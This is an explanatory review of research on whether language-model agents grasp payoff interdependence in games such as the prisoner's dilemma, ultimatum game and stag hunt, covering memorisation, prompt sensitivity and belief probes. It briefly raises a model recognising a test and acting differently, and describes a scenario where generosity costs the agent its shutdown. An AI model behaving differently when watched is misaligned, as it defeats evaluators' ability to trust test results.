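# Whether AI agents understand interdependence and act in non-zero-sum ways in strategic settings

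## What it means for two agents' results to depend on each other

Two agents are interdependent when what one gets depends partly on what the other does. Neighbours who draw water from the same well are interdependent, as are two shops on the same street that set their own prices. Game theory, the mathematical study of such situations, describes each one as a game consisting of a set of players, the actions open to each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player.

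Researchers now run these games with language-model agents. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, becomes an agent when someone gives it a situation and a goal and lets it choose actions as well as write text. People already use such agents where other parties' choices matter. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) mentions budget allocation, shared computing power and negotiations over common resources. An agent that treats every such job as a contest will miss gains that both sides could have had, while one that cooperates out of habit can give something up without benefiting anyone. Researchers therefore want to know whether these agents understand how their results and other players' results depend on each other, and whether their choices reflect that understanding.

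### The basic games

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the other side's loss. Chess is the standard example, since a win for White is a loss for Black. All other games are non-zero-sum. A few of those contain no conflict, as when two friends try to turn up at the same café. Mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict, are far more common. In their survey of work on language-model agents, *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026) place most realistic settings in this class.

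The best-known mixed-motive game is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players, here Ana and Ben, each choose to cooperate or to defect without seeing the other's choice. Ana's payoff stands first in each cell:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Ana defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ana gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If Ben defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is therefore her dominant action, meaning that it gives her more than any other action, whatever Ben does. Ben's payoffs are the same, so if each player looks after their own payoff, both defect and get 1. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. If both cooperated, each would get 3, which is a joint gain, an outcome that leaves every player better off than the one it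 is compared with. The game is a social dilemma, a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by defecting although all do better if all cooperate.

The public goods game extends the same problem to a group. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version with three players who each start with one unit. A player can keep the unit or contribute it to a pool, which grows by half and is then split evenly among all three, whether or not they contributed. A contributed unit returns only half a unit to its owner, so keeping it is the dominant strategy. Yet each player ends up with 1.5 units if everyone contributes, compared with 1 if everyone keeps.

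The stag hunt has no dominant action. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. If half a stag is worth 4, a hare 3, and hunting stag alone 0, then both hunting stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare, which is worse for both. A hunter who is sure the other will hunt stag has no reason to switch to hare, so the difficulty is whether each can trust the other to hunt stag.

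In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, say $10, and a responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. The two players disagree about the split but share an interest in reaching an agreement, and a responder who cared only about the money would accept any offer above zero.

All this assumes that the players meet once, in a one-shot game. In a repeated game they play again and remember earlier rounds, which changes which choice is in a player's own interest. Suppose Ana and Ben each cooperate until the other defects, then defect in every later round. Ana gets 3 in every round if she keeps cooperating. If she defects, she gets 5 once and 1 in each round after that. If another round follows with probability δ, cooperating gives her at least as high an expected total when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2. A player who cares only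 about its own total can therefore still cooperate in a repeated game.

### How strongly the results depend on each other

The social psychologists Harold Kelley and John Thibaut developed interdependence theory, which offers a way to measure how mixed a mixed-motive game is. It splits a player's payoff into a part that depends on the player's own choice, a part that depends on the partner's choice, and a part that depends on how the two choices combine. Calculating these parts takes only a few averages. *Power effects on interindividual and intergroup competition* (Wildschut and Insko, 2025) applies the method to experiments on power.

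When Ana cooperates, she gets 3 or 0 depending on Ben, an average of 1.5. When she defects, she gets 5 or 1, an average of 3. Her own choice therefore changes her average payoff by 1.5. When Ben cooperates, she gets 3 or 5, an average of 4, and when he defects, she gets 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. His choice changes her average payoff by 3.5, more than twice as much as hers does. Whether their choices match has a smaller effect of 0.5, since she averages 2 when they match and 2.5 when they differ.

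The same numbers give the degree of conflict. Write the effect of cooperating as −1.5 on oneself and +3.5 on the partner, and the effect of matching as −0.5. Across the four outcomes, the correlation between Ana's payoff and Ben's is

(2 × (−1.5) × 3.5 + (−0.5)²) / (1.5² + 3.5² + 0.5²) = −10.25 / 14.75 ≈ −0.69.

A correlation of −1 between the players' payoffs means a zero-sum game, and +1 means pure common interest. This prisoner's dilemma, at −0.69, is much closer to zero-sum, but each player still gets 2 points more when both cooperate than when both defect.

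Two games with the same name can differ widely on this scale. Suppose the payoffs change to 10 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 11 and 0 when one player defects and the other cooperates. Defecting still dominates, so this is still a prisoner's dilemma, but cooperating now lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 10, and the correlation rises to about −0.20. An agent that only recognises the game as a prisoner's dilemma misses that difference. Understanding of interdependence is therefore testable. An agent has it to the extent that its predictions and choices change correctly when the link between the payoffs changes, and stay the same when only the wording changes.

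### How a trial runs

In a trial with a language-model agent, the code around the model builds a text prompt containing the rules, the payoffs, usually a goal, and, in a repeated game, the record of earlier rounds. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call this code the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. The model replies with a choice, sometimes after writing out its reasoning, which is called a chain of thought. The harness extracts the choice from the reply, gets the other player's choice in the same way, calculates the payoffs, and adds the result to the next prompt. The model keeps no memory between calls, so each prompt has to contain everything it should remember.

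Researchers fill in this outline differently. Tewolde and colleagues instruct each model to maximise its own total points. They leave out the names of the games and give the actions neutral labels such as "A1", so that a model cannot simply recall the situation from memory. Models can also answer with probabilities, and the harness then draws an action from them. By contrast, the basic prompt that Huynh and colleagues use includes the name of the game, a "climate account" and a "disaster", but does not state the player's goal.

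In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) build a small economy in which models do tasks for credits and pay for their own upkeep. In one prompt, the agent holds 9 credits, owes 10 at the end of the round, and chooses between two packages of work. The first pays the agent 1 credit and another model nothing. The second pays the agent nothing and the other model 100 credits, but leaves the agent's balance below zero after upkeep, which means shutdown under the rules.

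Researchers can't really pay a model. As Perrault and Wilder point out, it is unclear what preferences models have, and researchers mostly rely on models to play along with rewards that exist only in the scenario. A trial measures how a model acts when told that points matter, and this behavior may or may not carry over to a job where something is at stake.

### Four explanations of one cooperative move

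When an agent cooperates in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the move alone is weak evidence of how it chose, because different processes can lead to the same move. The agent may be recalling a standard answer, since people have written about this game for decades and the payoff table may look familiar. It may be responding to the wording, cooperating when the prompt mentions partners and community but defecting when it mentions rivals. It may tend to be kind whatever the payoffs are. Or it may have computed its choice from the payoffs, for instance by giving some value to the partner's points as well as its own.

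These explanations come apart once a researcher varies the situation:

| Explanation | Same story, different payoffs | Same payoffs, different wording | Cooperating benefits nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled script | Choice stays the same | Choice changes if the game becomes hard to recognise | Cooperates if the game looks familiar |
| Obedience to the wording | Choice stays the same | Choice changes | Depends on the wording |
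| Kindness whatever the payoffs | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Computed from the payoffs | Choice changes where the payoffs call for it | Choice stays the same | Stops cooperating |

No single type of test is enough to show that an agent understands interdependence. Altered-payoff tests, which keep a familiar story and change the numbers, can reveal that a model is repeating a memorized response, but a model that always cooperates out of kindness would also keep giving the same answer. A cooperation rate from only one set of payoffs is even weaker evidence. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) criticizes earlier work on this point because such a rate could reflect a stable property of the model, the particular scale and framing, or some other strategic rule.

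Wording itself affects how models play. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), two copies of one model take different roles in a small coordination game called Cat & Dog. Rewording the game changed how the models played, in ways the paper describes as arbitrary. A player reasoning from the payoffs would have had no reason to play differently.

Huynh and colleagues tested five models in a game in which six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool ends below 120, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with a probability that all players know. When that probability is zero, contributing makes a player poorer without benefiting anyone else. Four of the five models contributed anyway. They still contributed when neutral wording replaced phrases such as "climate account", but most contributed less when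 told that only their own final payoff mattered.

Generosity cannot explain this, since nobody received anything. The models look more like they were following a script of paying an equal share. It is also possible that, because they were given no goal, they assumed the aim was to reach the target, in which case they misread the task more than the payoffs.

Even a choice that follows the payoffs can have different motives. An agent that gives up credits for another may value the other's success, or may expect a favour in return. Perrault and Wilder separate these motives by varying whether future partners will learn of the decision. If the agent is less generous when they won't, at least part of its generosity was meant to earn later favours. They suggest a similar comparison for an agent that cooperates with a copy of itself. If it cares about the copy, it should keep cooperating even when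 the copy's rewards conflict with its own, but if it cooperated only because the two shared goals, it should stop.

### Ability and orientation

An agent's ability to find joint gains is easy to confuse with its orientation toward the other side. Ability is whether the agent can see that a joint gain exists and which choices lead to it. Orientation is the weight, whether positive, zero or negative, that its choices give to the other side's payoff. Psychologists measure this in people as social value orientation. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) draws much the same distinction between cooperative capabilities and cooperative dispositions.

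The prisoner's dilemma above shows how the two combine. Suppose Ana adds a fraction *w* of Ben's payoff to her own. If Ben cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3*w* to her and defecting is worth 5, so she should cooperate only if *w* is above two thirds. If Ben defects, cooperating is worth 5*w* and defecting 1 + *w*, so she should cooperate only if *w* is above one quarter. If *w* is zero, she should defect in both cases. Even if Ana understands the game perfectly, she may therefore cooperate always, never, or only when she expects Ben to defect. We can judge her ability from her choice only if we already know her orientation and what she expects Ben to do.

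This is why defection in a one-shot dilemma is poor evidence that an agent fails to understand interdependence. Tewolde and colleagues gave six models four social dilemmas and always told them to maximise their own points. The five newer models defected consistently, in most cases every time, which was the correct choice under that instruction. Under the same instruction, these models cooperated far more once players could sign contracts that attached payments to particular actions, so they could find the cooperative outcome when it earned them more points.

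GPT-4o, the oldest of the six models, was the only one that cooperated in the plain dilemmas, doing so about half of the time in most of them. In some trials, it correctly identified the dominant action in its reasoning but still submitted a random mixture to "stay unpredictable". Judged by cooperation alone, it would seem to understand interdependence best of the six.

People's defections are ambiguous too. Wildschut and Insko asked 398 students for their reasons after a single choice in a prisoner's dilemma or a version with unequal power. Competitive choices correlated with wanting to earn as much as possible (0.51), wanting to earn more than the other side (0.43), and distrust (0.37). Of these, only the wish to earn more than the other side is directed against the partner, and distrust is a belief about what the partner will do.

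Huynh and colleagues tested ability separately by asking the models, during some of their games, whether the average payoff was higher if the group reached the target through equal contributions or if it contributed nothing and missed the target. The right answer changes when the risk of catastrophe passes one half. At a risk of one in ten, a group that contributes nothing keeps 36 units per player on average, and a group that reaches the target by equal shares keeps 20. Several models ranked the plans correctly and reversed the ranking as the risk rose, yet their contributions hardly changed. A strong dislike of gambling might justify contributing at low risk, but concern for the group does not, because contributing leaves the whole group worse off on average. Unless the models had such a dislike, they did not use the knowledge they showed when asked to decide how much to contribute.

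## Whether agents compute from the payoffs or recall a familiar game

Textbooks, exam answers and research papers explain the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game so often that a language model may recall the right move from its training text without working it out. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that in well-known games models normally retrieve and recombine solutions they have read instead of deriving one from the payoffs.

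The training text contains more than one answer, though. The textbook solution to the ultimatum game is for the responder to accept any offer above zero, but Teo notes that people in experiments often refuse offers below roughly 30% of the sum. A model that recalls the theory would play differently from one that recalls the experiments, and neither would have computed its move from the payoffs. To detect either kind of recall, a researcher has to change a familiar game so that the remembered answer is wrong, or use a game that nobody has written about.

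### Familiar games with altered payoffs

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses a test suite called SILICA, which contains five games with known results from experiments on people. Each game has a standard version and a second version with a new cover story and new action names but the same payoffs. A third version changes these surface details and also shifts the numbers. The last, altered-payoff version makes the behaviour people usually show in the game unprofitable.

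In SILICA's ultimatum game, the players split 100 points. Normally a responder who refuses gets nothing, but in the altered-payoff version it gets 40. A responder who wants points should now refuse any offer below 40. One that copies how people usually play the standard game refuses offers below about 30 and accepts the rest, so it accepts 37, which is 3 points less than it would get by refusing. Both would refuse 20 and accept 45, so only offers between about 30 and 40 can distinguish them.

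At first, each model played both roles, and seven of nine models never made an offer in that range. Bin Tareaf therefore gave the responders a fixed list of offers (10, 20, 25, 30, 33, 37, 40, 45 and 50), with twenty games at each. The answers show where a model's threshold lies, that is, where it switches from refusing to accepting. Of the twelve models, one put its threshold in the right place:

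| Threshold once refusing paid 40 | Models |
|---|---|
| In the right place | R1-Distill, which refused offers of 10 to 37 in over 95% of games and accepted 40 and above |
| Moved up, but not to the right place by Bin Tareaf's count | Qwen3-14B (from 25 to 33), Qwen2.5-7B (from 33 to 40) |
| Moved down | Qwen2.5-14B (from 33 to 10), Mistral (from 50 to 45) |
| Appeared for the first time, at 30 | Qwen3-32B |
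| Did not move | Three models |
| No clear threshold | Qwen3-8B, Phi-3, Llama-3.1 |

R1-Distill was also the only model in the group trained for reasoning. This suggests that reasoning training helps, but the evidence comes from one model that completed only part of the test suite.

A simple average would have hidden most of these differences. A model that refuses every offer makes the profitable choice on at least six of the nine, so it scores at least 67% without using the payoffs. Qwen1.5 and Gemma-2 refused nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting is always the profitable choice.

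Bin Tareaf regards Qwen3-32B as the clearest case of a memorised boundary, because its new threshold fell at about a third of the sum, where people's thresholds usually fall. But a slightly generous agent that computed correctly from the payoffs could behave the same way. If the model gives the proposer's points a weight *w*, and a refusal still leaves the proposer with nothing, then accepting an offer *x* is worth *x* + *w*(100 − *x*) and refusing is worth 40. With *w* between about 0.105 and 0.142, the responder should refuse 30 and accept 33, as Qwen3-32B did. Such a responder would also accept every offer in the standard game, so it would have no threshold there.

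Qwen3-8B's choices are just as hard to interpret. It accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when refusing would have earned it 40. It may have ignored the new rule, recalled the textbook advice to accept anything, or given the proposer's points more than a third of the weight of its own. Changing the number of points for refusing again, say to 60, would help separate these explanations. The boundary between refused and accepted offers would rise if a model computed it from the payoffs, but stay near 30 if the model had memorised it.

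Results from the altered prisoner's dilemma are easier to interpret. In the standard ten-round game, people defect more in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earns a player more in every round, whatever the partner does. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of the final rounds. Three of the ten models with usable results showed this pattern of last-round defection, which fits the familiar game even though it earned them less under the new payoffs.

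Bin Tareaf got a similar result with a naming game in which 24 agents meet in random pairs and each proposes a name from a list of ten. Normally the agents earn points by matching, and most models soon settle on one shared name. When mismatches were rewarded instead, the tendency to settle on one name did not reverse.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they recognised each experiment. Their answers did not predict any of their behaviour in the games, so a model's ability to name a game is a poor guide to whether it will follow the familiar pattern of play.

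All twelve models were small and open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and they ran on a single consumer graphics card. The results don't show how the strongest models of 2026 behave.

### Games that did not exist before the test

In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) filled payoff tables with random whole numbers from −9 to 9, with no story or game names. Each table was a two-player zero-sum game, and the model had to give the probability with which each player should choose each action.

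To score an answer, they calculated how far it was from a Nash equilibrium. Let *A* be the table of the row player's payoffs, and let *p* and *q* be the proposed probabilities for the row and column players. The exploitability of the answer is

max over rows of (*Aq*) − min over columns of (*pA*).

The first part is the most the row player could get against *q*. The second is the least the row player would get if the column player replied to *p* as well as possible. At a Nash equilibrium the two are equal, and exploitability is zero. Take this table, which shows the row player's payoffs:

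| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3 | −1 |
| **Down** | −2 | 2 |

At the equilibrium, the row player chooses Up half the time, and the column player chooses Left three eighths of the time. Suppose a model answers "always Up" and "always Left". The row player gets 3 and can't gain by switching, but the column player could switch to Right and reduce the row player's payoff to −1. Exploitability is therefore 3 − (−1) = 4. Nie and colleagues divide this by twice the range of the payoffs, here 10, to get 0.4. They counted an answer as a success if it scored below 0.1.

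Nie and colleagues' main model, Qwen3.5-9B, recognises the famous games. On random payoff tables, it succeeded on 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even counting only the best of its four attempts. Greater difficulty cannot explain the whole drop, because a crude rule, choosing the action whose worst result is least bad, solved 72% of the two-action games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt cut the model's success on two-action games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues suspect that the model was matching the examples instead of learning a method from them.

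The required answer format, which contained only the two lists of probabilities, may still explain part of the failure. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, gave a valid answer only 8% of the time, so its near-zero score is weak evidence about its reasoning.

The same small model did much better after training on solved games with two and three actions. It then succeeded on 61% of five-action games, a size it had never seen in training. Nie and colleagues also checked whether its answers had the properties a real calculation would have. Reordering the rows and columns should only reorder the answer. Adding a constant to every payoff, or multiplying them all by a positive number, should not change the answer. On a score from 0 to 1, the average difference was at most 0.054 after reordering and 0.044 after shifting and scaling.

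They also hid three-action games inside tables with twelve actions per player. When no sensible player would choose the added actions, the trained model succeeded 95% of the time. When the added payoffs were random, so that the extra actions mattered, its success rate fell to 6%. A model that only recognized a familiar block of numbers would have done equally well in both cases. The untrained model failed in both.

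The strongest models of 2026 do far better on unfamiliar games. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that invents betting games with cards. In one eight-card game, players can look at an opponent's card at a 50% risk of having to pay a chip, and they lose points for each King at the end. The researchers selected 50 of these games and had twelve models play each other for chips.

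Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate perfect play for 27 of the games. Five frontier models broke even against a perfect opponent, with an average loss of 0.004 chips per deal, while the three weakest models lost 0.88. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate. In 99.1% of its decisions, no other move would have earned it more against perfect play. Because the games were new, the models can't have memorised the solutions, but they could draw on general knowledge of poker, which the researchers count as part of the skill they want to measure.

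These are strong results, but the games are zero-sum, so a player needs only one number for each outcome. In a mixed-motive game, an agent has to track both players' payoffs and notice which outcomes raise both. Shadarevian and colleagues added six games of other kinds, including a market and a negotiation, and ten of the models ranked in nearly the same order in these as in the betting games. The ranking shows which models do better against others, but not whether two models find a deal that is good for both.

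The contract experiments by Tewolde and colleagues are better evidence for mixed-motive games, since recalling a single answer would not lead agents to defect without contracts but cooperate when they have contracts.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) also uses random payoffs, but to study what models believe about their opponents.

### Changing only the form

An agent that computes from the payoffs should also ignore changes that don't affect the game, such as listing the two actions in the opposite order. Earlier models often failed this test. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (Herr, Acero and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, with the actions labelled only A and B. When GPT-4o had to answer without reasoning in the stag hunt, it chose A 25% of the time when A was listed first and 74% of the time when A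 was listed second. When it wrote out its reasoning first, the rates were closer, at 27% and 57%.

The order of the options could change a model's reasoning as well as its choice. In one example, a model chose to hunt hare when hare was listed second and justified the choice as safer. When stag was listed second, it chose stag and gave the same justification, although a lone stag hunter gets nothing.

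Herr and colleagues also questioned earlier claims that models favor cooperation. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tended to choose the action with the largest possible total payoff, even when it was not the best choice, and in a prisoner's dilemma that action is cooperation. An early study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, included in Teo's survey of fifteen studies, found that the story used to frame a game affected how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 played.

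Small models still have these problems. In SILICA's repeated prisoner's dilemma, swapping the order of the two actions lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B, which otherwise cooperated 85% of the time, and by 40 points in Llama-3.1. However, across the three SILICA games with enough runs for a statistical test, changes of form had a clear effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content, such as telling the agent to be selfish, had a clear effect in 56 of 111.

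Much of that sensitivity to content is reasonable, since an agent told to be selfish should play differently. Some of it is harder to defend, such as the 99-point drop in Qwen3-8B's cooperation when it was told to reason step by step, which was also classed as a content change. Most of the altered conditions had only ten runs per model, so smaller effects of changes in form may have gone unnoticed.

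Commercial models can also play differently when only the format of the prompt changes. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of identical agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent's prompt contained instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit in its opponent, and stay competitive. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds when these instructions were written as ordinary sentences but in 23.0% when they were written as a bulleted list, and its score fell by about half as a result.

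The list differed slightly from the sentences because it gave "Stay strategic and competitive" a line of its own, which may have made competition seem more important. But the payoffs and the goal were the same, and an agent that works from them should not change its choice over so slight a difference. Across three formats, cooperation varied by up to 78 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 8 in DeepSeek-V3.2. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk mattered less. The largest difference was 19 points for GPT-5.2 and between 3 and 9 for the other models.

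Repeated play can magnify a small difference. Switching from sentences to bullets changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules, and 75 against a copy of itself. One likely reason is that an early defection leads the other copy to defect too, and neither returns to cooperation. The effect was larger against a copy for three of the four models and smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

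The size of the payoffs can also affect how agents play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a test that multiplies every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same factor. If mutual cooperation earns 6 points and successful defection earns 10, a factor of ten turns these into 60 and 100. The payoffs keep their relative sizes, so an agent trying to maximize its points has no reason to change its play. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* found that Claude, Grok, Qwen and Gemini models departed further from simple, well-known strategies as the payoffs grew, while GPT kept to them about as closely as before.

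Researchers can keep such biases out of their averages by randomising how a game is presented. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models, labelling the actions with neutral pairs of letters and randomising their order. This stops an order bias from favouring one action overall, but it doesn't show how much a particular model depends on order. Affonso also planned to vary the cover story and the goal, but did not do so on a large scale.

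Some apparent effects come from the test harness, not the model. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined 1,855 games from their own earlier work. A length limit had cut some models off before they gave an answer, and the code had silently filled in a fixed move. This invalidated their results for one model, Kimi K2.

A separate error had reversed their finding on wording. After correcting it, they found that rewording a bluffing game left Claude Haiku's bluffing rate at about 59% but raised GPT-4o-mini's from 8% to at least 65%. The harness that Ye and colleagues used carries a similar risk, because it counts any answer that is still unreadable after one retry as defection. A format that produced more unreadable answers would therefore make a model look less cooperative.

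### The objection to classic games as tests

Some researchers doubt that results from games like the prisoner's dilemma are good evidence of how agents will behave in real work. The games appear in the training data, and a model's choices depend heavily on context. Agents may pursue goals so weakly that what looks like cooperation is only poor play. The games are also much simpler than real tasks, and a model may recognise that it is being tested and act differently.

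These experiments best address the concern that agents recall games from their training data. A remembered answer doesn't help with a new payoff table, and changing a familiar game's payoffs can make that answer visibly wrong. The results vary by model. Most of the small models in SILICA failed to adjust properly, while frontier models play new betting games almost perfectly. However, Bin Tareaf did not test frontier models on the altered-payoff games, and the main GENSTRAT games offer no joint gains.

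Weak pursuit of goals is now a less convincing explanation for the best models, at least when the prompt tells them what to maximise. A model that finds the best move in 99% of its decisions is clearly able to pursue chips. The explanation remains plausible for small models and for prompts that state no goal, such as the basic prompt in Huynh and colleagues' climate game.

The experiments measure how much behaviour depends on context, but they don't remove that dependence. If a bulleted list can cut GPT-5.2's cooperation from 98% to 23%, each figure describes the model under one particular prompt, not its general character. A company that deployed the model with a third prompt could not predict its behaviour from these two figures. Testing many versions of a prompt would at least show the range of cooperation rates.

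Games with new payoff tables are still simple, and the new tables may make it easier for a model to recognise a test, since few real jobs involve choosing between actions A and B for points. One proposed remedy is to test separate abilities and tendencies, each in many different tasks, rather than treat a single cooperation rate as the result. For example, researchers would test whether an agent notices an outcome that is better for both sides, or keeps a promise when breaking it would benefit the agent. They would then use whole games to check whether those measurements predict what happens when agents interact.

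## Whether agents model the other player and act on that model

An agent that reads a payoff table correctly may still not know what to do, because the best action often depends on what the other player will do. The agent then has to predict the other player's choice and pick the best response, which is the action with the highest payoff if the prediction is right.

The stag hunt shows how the two come apart. These are one hunter's payoffs, with the same numbers as before:

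| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3 | 3 |

If the hunter expects the partner to hunt stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 4*p* on average and hunting hare is worth 3, so stag is the best response when *p* is above three quarters. Suppose the partner hunts stag 90% of the time. A hunter who estimates this correctly but hunts hare gets 3 instead of an average of 3.6, and has failed to act on a good prediction. If the hunter instead puts the chance at 50%, hare is the correct response to a bad prediction. Both hunters choose hare, which usually leaves the partner with nothing, so we can't tell from the move alone whether a hunter predicted badly or failed to act on a good prediction.

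### Good predictions and poor play

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others know, want or intend. Most tests of it in language models consist of questions about a story, so they measure whether a model can make these inferences but not whether it acts on them.

An early experiment found that GPT-4 could model the other player without acting on that model. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 play ten rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. The partner alternated between the two options, as people often do, but GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite. When asked to predict the partner's next move, it predicted the alternation correctly from round 5 as a player and from round 3 as an outside observer. When it had to predict the partner's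 move before choosing its own, it began to alternate too, from round 6.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes this method as two prompts in each round, one for a prediction and one for the best reply to it. The first prompt may have helped because GPT-4 had to give its choice as a single token (a word or piece of a word), so the prediction was the only thing it could write before acting.

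In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) argue that most theory of mind tests for language models are broken because they test whether a model can predict another agent's behavior but not whether it acts on the prediction. In their own test, a model played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time, with 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Llama-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the opponent's moves but scored 0.97 points per round less than perfect play, about as badly as choosing at random. Had it acted on its predictions, it would have fallen only 0.05 points per round short. A simple program that learned from past results fell 0.08 short.

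Choosing each move a third of the time is the Nash equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, and no opponent can exploit it. This is a sensible precaution against a clever opponent, but hardly against one that has played Rock for dozens of rounds. Concern for the opponent's score wouldn't explain it either. If a model adds a fraction *w* of the opponent's points to its own, a win is worth 1 − *w* and a tie is worth 0, so a win is still better for any *w* below one.

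Llama-3 70B still played poorly when Riemer and colleagues told it the opponent's next move, so that it didn't need to predict. It lost 0.24 points per round, or 0.15 when the prompt also stressed maximising its reward. Asking the model for a prediction before it chose its own move lowered its loss from 0.44 to 0.26 in rock, paper, scissors, but in the Battle of the Sexes the loss was 1.39 without a prediction and 1.61 with one.

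DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained for reasoning, showed the opposite pattern. It lost only 0.07 points per round in rock, paper, scissors, although it correctly predicted just 63.7% of the opponent's moves when asked. If it had acted on those predictions, it would have lost 0.54 points per round. Riemer and colleagues call this result puzzling. It means that the accuracy of a model's stated predictions doesn't prove how well it plays.

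### Estimates inside the model

Jan Sobotka, Mustafa Karabag and Ufuk Topcu looked for the same split in models' internal activity. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, they tested three open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in three kinds of game:

- In the matrix games, a model saw a random payoff table with two actions per player and a record of up to 30 earlier rounds, then chose its next action.
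- In a simplified poker game, three players each held one of 20 numbered cards and bet for up to three rounds.
- In The Chameleon, a party game, all players but one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and they vote on who doesn't know it.

Each game has a hidden fact that a good player would try to work out, such as how often the opponent chooses each action, which card it holds, or who the chameleon is. To measure a model's estimate of this fact, the researchers asked the model to state it and also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the answer from the model's internal activity just before it chose an action. They then tested the probes on games not used in training. They call a probe's reading an "internal belief", meaning the best estimate a simple probe can extract, whether or not the model uses it.

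The internal estimate was more accurate than the stated one in four of five tasks. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers could not train an ordinary probe and used a weaker method. A probe might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the model, so they trained the same kind of classifier on the raw record of the game. That classifier stayed near chance for the opponent's type and the Nash equilibrium, which suggests that the model had computed something about both. It predicted the opponent's action frequencies nearly as well as the probe did, so the probe's success there may show little more than that the model had stored the earlier moves.

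Even the internal estimates were often inaccurate, which Sobotka and colleagues call the observation-belief gap. When the prompt described two possible types of opponent by how often each chose A, probes on the larger models identified the right type more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type also behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds.

The estimates also became less responsive to new evidence. Suppose one type of opponent plays A 28% of the time and a second type plays it 63% of the time. Each time the opponent plays A, the odds that it is the second type should rise by a factor of 0.63/0.28 = 2.25. Llama's internal estimates moved by about the right amount early in a game, but too little later. By round 10 of the matrix games, the correlation between the models' actual and correct updates had fallen to less than half its starting value. Such an agent would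 probably be slow to notice that a partner had turned cooperative after a bad start.

The second gap, between belief and action, was larger. For each matrix game, the researchers calculated the best response to the model's own decoded estimate and compared its payoff with that of the model's actual choices. The best response earned more in about 95% of games. For Llama, it captured 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent.

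The 95% figure makes the failure look more dramatic than it may be, because it counts small gains as well as large ones. A model that gives even a little probability to the worse action can do slightly better by dropping it. The size of the loss is more telling. Llama covered 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play, where

distance covered = (model's payoff − random payoff) / (optimal payoff − random payoff).

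In a single game with two actions, this would mean choosing the better action about 67% of the time instead of 50%. Using only the model's most likely action instead of its full set of probabilities did not change the conclusion.

Part of the loss came from Llama's preference for the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response, but the probability it gave B when B was best was much lower and varied widely. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not the position in the list.

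Sobotka and colleagues used steering to test whether the internal estimates influenced choices. They took the direction in the model's internal activity that the probe had learned to associate with, say, an opponent who plays A more often, and added activity in that direction while leaving the prompt unchanged. They then compared the model's choices with those it made when the opponent really did play that way. In the matrix games, steering moved the choices toward this target in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, gpt-oss stayed at about chance, as did the models in The Chameleon, where the readout had already been poor.

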